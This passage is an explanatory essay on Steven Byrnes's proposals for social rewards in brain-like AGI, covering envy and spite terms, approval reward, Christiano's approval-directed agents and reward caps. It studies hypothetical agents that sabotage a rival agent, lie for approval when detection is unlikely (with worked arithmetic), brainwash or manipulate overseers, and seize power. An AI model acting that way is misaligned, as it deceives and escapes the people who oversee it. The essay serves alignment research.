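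Penalizing agents for being behind or ahead of others could help them cooperate. In one game, apples grew back only if the agents left enough unpicked, and agents penalized for being behind punished those that picked too many. In another, apples grew only if an agent cleaned a river, and agents penalized for being ahead did more of the cleaning.

If the forecaster had this reward, with approval in place of apples, sabotage would change its reward by 0.5*α* − *β* and better forecasts would change it by 1 + 0.5*α* − 0.5*β*. Better forecasts would always do more for its reward than sabotage. But sabotage would still increase the reward if *α* were more than twice *β*, so a programmer who included the comparison for the sake of fairness would do well to leave out the envy term.

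People can also ruin a shared resource by comparing themselves with others. *Mine or ours?* describes an experiment in which people increasingly depleted such a resource, and tries to explain this with a model of people who learn by comparing their own outcome with how much others harvest.

### What Byrnes would leave out

In 2026 Byrnes described which human social rewards he would give a brain-like AGI. He would keep Sympathy Reward, which makes an agent want people to feel good, but he thinks it would be dangerous on its own. An agent that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He would add Approval Reward because, in people, it also leads to respect for others' wishes and pride in following norms.

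He would leave out the drive to feel feared, and probably also the rewards tied to enemies, such as pleasure in their misery. The programmer could do this by making the agent's reward circuit treat everyone as a friend. An agent without spite could still stand up to bullies, because it would care about their victims.

This would remove one reason for sabotage, since the forecaster could never enjoy the navigator's failure for its own sake. But Byrnes isn't sure a programmer can remove spite without causing other problems. The agent is supposed to recognise feelings in others partly by having similar feelings itself, so one that never felt spite might misread people who do. He suggests the agent may need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

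### Two routes to pride

Byrnes also wants the agent to take pride in being honest, and describes two ways it could acquire that pride. On the *person-first* route, it admires someone who values honesty and wants that person's approval. On the *desire-first* route, it already enjoys something related to honesty, comes to admire people who share that enjoyment, and then takes pride in being like them. The wine lover who becomes a proud connoisseur without any wine-drinking friends is an example of the desire-first route.

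Byrnes distrusts the person-first route because an agent that admires a supervisor, Hugh, will tend to learn to make a good impression on him. Hugh may approve of an honest report, a clever idea and a well-timed compliment, which have only his approval in common. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the agent seems. A programmer could try to stop the agent's values from changing after it had learned to win approval honestly but before it had learned to win it by deceit, but Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first.

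He expects the person-first route to produce an agent that has something like an ordinary status drive and would lie, cheat and steal for approval. The drive would be learned, but it would still lead to rivalry wherever admiration was scarce.

For the desire-first route, Byrnes would make the agent find confusion unpleasant and understanding enjoyable. Any capable agent avoids confusion because it interferes with the agent's goals, but this one would also be excited by people who explain things clearly. It would come to admire them, imagine their approval when it explained something well itself, and so become proud of telling people the truth. Byrnes thinks his own scrupulous honesty developed like this.

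He admits that the plan is convoluted, that he is unsure of the details, and that he may like it partly because it would produce a machine with his temperament. He used to think the last step relied on mistakenly assuming that other people share one's tastes, an error that an intelligent machine would soon correct. He now suspects that one's own excitement spills over into thoughts about other people, an effect that would be more likely to last.

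A false explanation can also end confusion as effectively as a true one. Someone who has just discovered a conspiracy theory may feel that everything suddenly makes sense and be eager to share it. The agent's enjoyment of understanding would have to depend on whether its explanations later make correct predictions, and this would be little protection in subjects where nobody can check the predictions for years.

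### Winning approval by deceit

An agent with no rank motive can still do a great deal of harm to get approval. Suppose an honest report would earn the forecaster 6, while a flattering false one would earn 8 if nobody found out and 0 if somebody did. If *q* is the probability that somebody finds out, lying pays when

8(1 − *q*) > 6,

or when *q* is below 25%. The other agents don't appear in this calculation, so removing every comparison from the reward would not change it.

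Byrnes imagines a much more powerful agent that brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so that they can adore it more than any human has ever adored anything. It could do this without caring whether anyone else was adored too.

The same arithmetic threatens the norms the agent has learned. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. He can picture this because people have roughly equal powers, so he might really be caught. As an agent becomes more capable, it will find more plans for which *q* is practically zero. If the prospect of disapproval were all that kept it honest, it would stop being honest just as it became able to do the most damage.

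Byrnes gives some reasons to think human honesty is sturdier than this. He minds lying even to people who wouldn't much care, and he is hardly bothered by annoying people when he disagrees with them and is sure he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, he should feel the opposite. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble despite holding great power in Singapore for about 30 years. But one leader is weak evidence, especially since Lee, as Byrnes accepts, never had absolute power.

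### Approving of acts instead of results

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to prevent manipulation in *Approval directed agents*. He imagines an agent, Arthur, that takes the actions its overseer, Hugh, would approve of. Byrnes discusses the idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), using a comparison from Abram Demski. An agent that wants a high score may edit its own scoring program, unless it uses its current program to judge that plan. Similarly, an agent that wants Hugh's approval may brainwash him, unless it judges that plan by what Hugh thinks now.

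Suppose brainwashing Hugh would make his approval 10, and an honest report would make it 6. An agent rewarded for his resulting approval would brainwash him. But Hugh as he is now would rate the plan to brainwash him 0, so an agent that chose by his present opinion would write the report.

Hugh's opinion is hard to get. Even a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans per second, so Hugh couldn't look at all of an agent's plans. The agent would need a learned model of Hugh, and the model could be wrong. Hugh also couldn't judge a plan he didn't understand, such as one for inventing a new technology, so the agent would either be held back or have to guess.

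Christiano answers that the agent can consider what Hugh would think if he had a very long time, many assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh could also use one such agent to help him oversee a more capable one. Byrnes doesn't think the training methods Christiano developed for this would work well enough to produce very powerful agents.

IssaRice reports another doubt in *Possibility of act-based agents*, that choosing the act with the highest approval still maximises a score. This matters most when the model of Hugh is imperfect. An agent that searches millions of plans for the one the model rates highest will tend to find plans that the model overrates, and some of these may be manipulative in ways Hugh would have noticed.

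### Capping the reward

A programmer could cap the reward so that an agent gains nothing from approval above a certain level. If the cap were 6, being adored would be worth no more to the forecaster than being moderately well liked. The cap would also weaken the effect of scarcity. Sabotage would still raise the forecaster's approval from 5 to 6.5, but only the rise to 6 would count. Sabotage and better forecasts would then each be worth 1, so the forecaster would no longer have a preference between them.

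A cap makes an agent care about reliability, which can favor either honest work or manipulation. Suppose a plan to manipulate the crew has a 99% chance of producing boundless admiration and otherwise earns nothing. With a cap of 6, the plan is worth 5.94, so the agent would rather do honest work that is certain to earn 6. But if honest work has only a 95% chance of pleasing the crew, it is worth 5.7, and the agent would choose manipulation.

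In a related proposal, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley suggest training AI systems to be so averse to risk that they prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes objects that an offer of payment matters only while people control what the AI can get. An AI already running on a hundred servers, each with its own income, would have no particular reason to care about one more payment. If people kept it under control and followed only the advice they found convincing, it would do better to give them advice that sounded good. A defender of the proposal replied that a risk-averse AI would accept an easy way to remove most of a danger, and wouldn't take over to remove the rest. Byrnes answered that once people defer to the AI, it can take what it wants without risk.

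### Pride in a self-image

Byrnes thinks human pride already works somewhat like Christiano's agent. If Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, Alex would love to have Hugh's approval but wouldn't want to get it by pretending to be honest. As soon as Alex thinks of the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, even though it might impress the real Hugh later. Adam Smith similarly distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it in the eighteenth century.

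Someone can take pride in the imagined approval of a figure they have no way to manipulate. People try to live up to Jesus, for example, or to a cartoon character. An agent with this kind of pride might therefore keep its standards even when it was far more powerful than everyone around it.

Byrnes accepts that Alex may trick Hugh despite his pride if he has a strong enough reason. A commenter on Byrnes's article raised a more basic problem, that nothing corrects an imagined judge who is wrong. An agent could go on being proud of conduct that horrified every real person it dealt with.

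Letting real approval correct the agent brings back the original danger, because each successful deception would teach it that deception feels good. Freezing its feelings about honesty would prevent this, but it would also preserve any mistakes the agent had already made, in a world that might soon be very different from the one it learned in. Byrnes finds both options unattractive and has no firm answer.

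An agent could also follow the norms while gradually changing them. If it wanted people to be pleased with it and was proud of respecting their customs, it might encourage customs that made people easier to please. Byrnes replies that an agent with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. But it would disapprove only if it regarded the slow change as manipulation, and people often don't see their own influence on others that way.

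Another commenter asked what would happen if an agent came to want the approval of other copies of itself. Thousands of copies could admire one another equally, without rivalry or any wish for rank, and take pride in standards that no human had approved. Byrnes concludes that the right kind of pride could survive even an extreme imbalance of power, but only with a particular kind of design. He hasn't yet found a design he trusts, and he expects even his favourite plan to fail.
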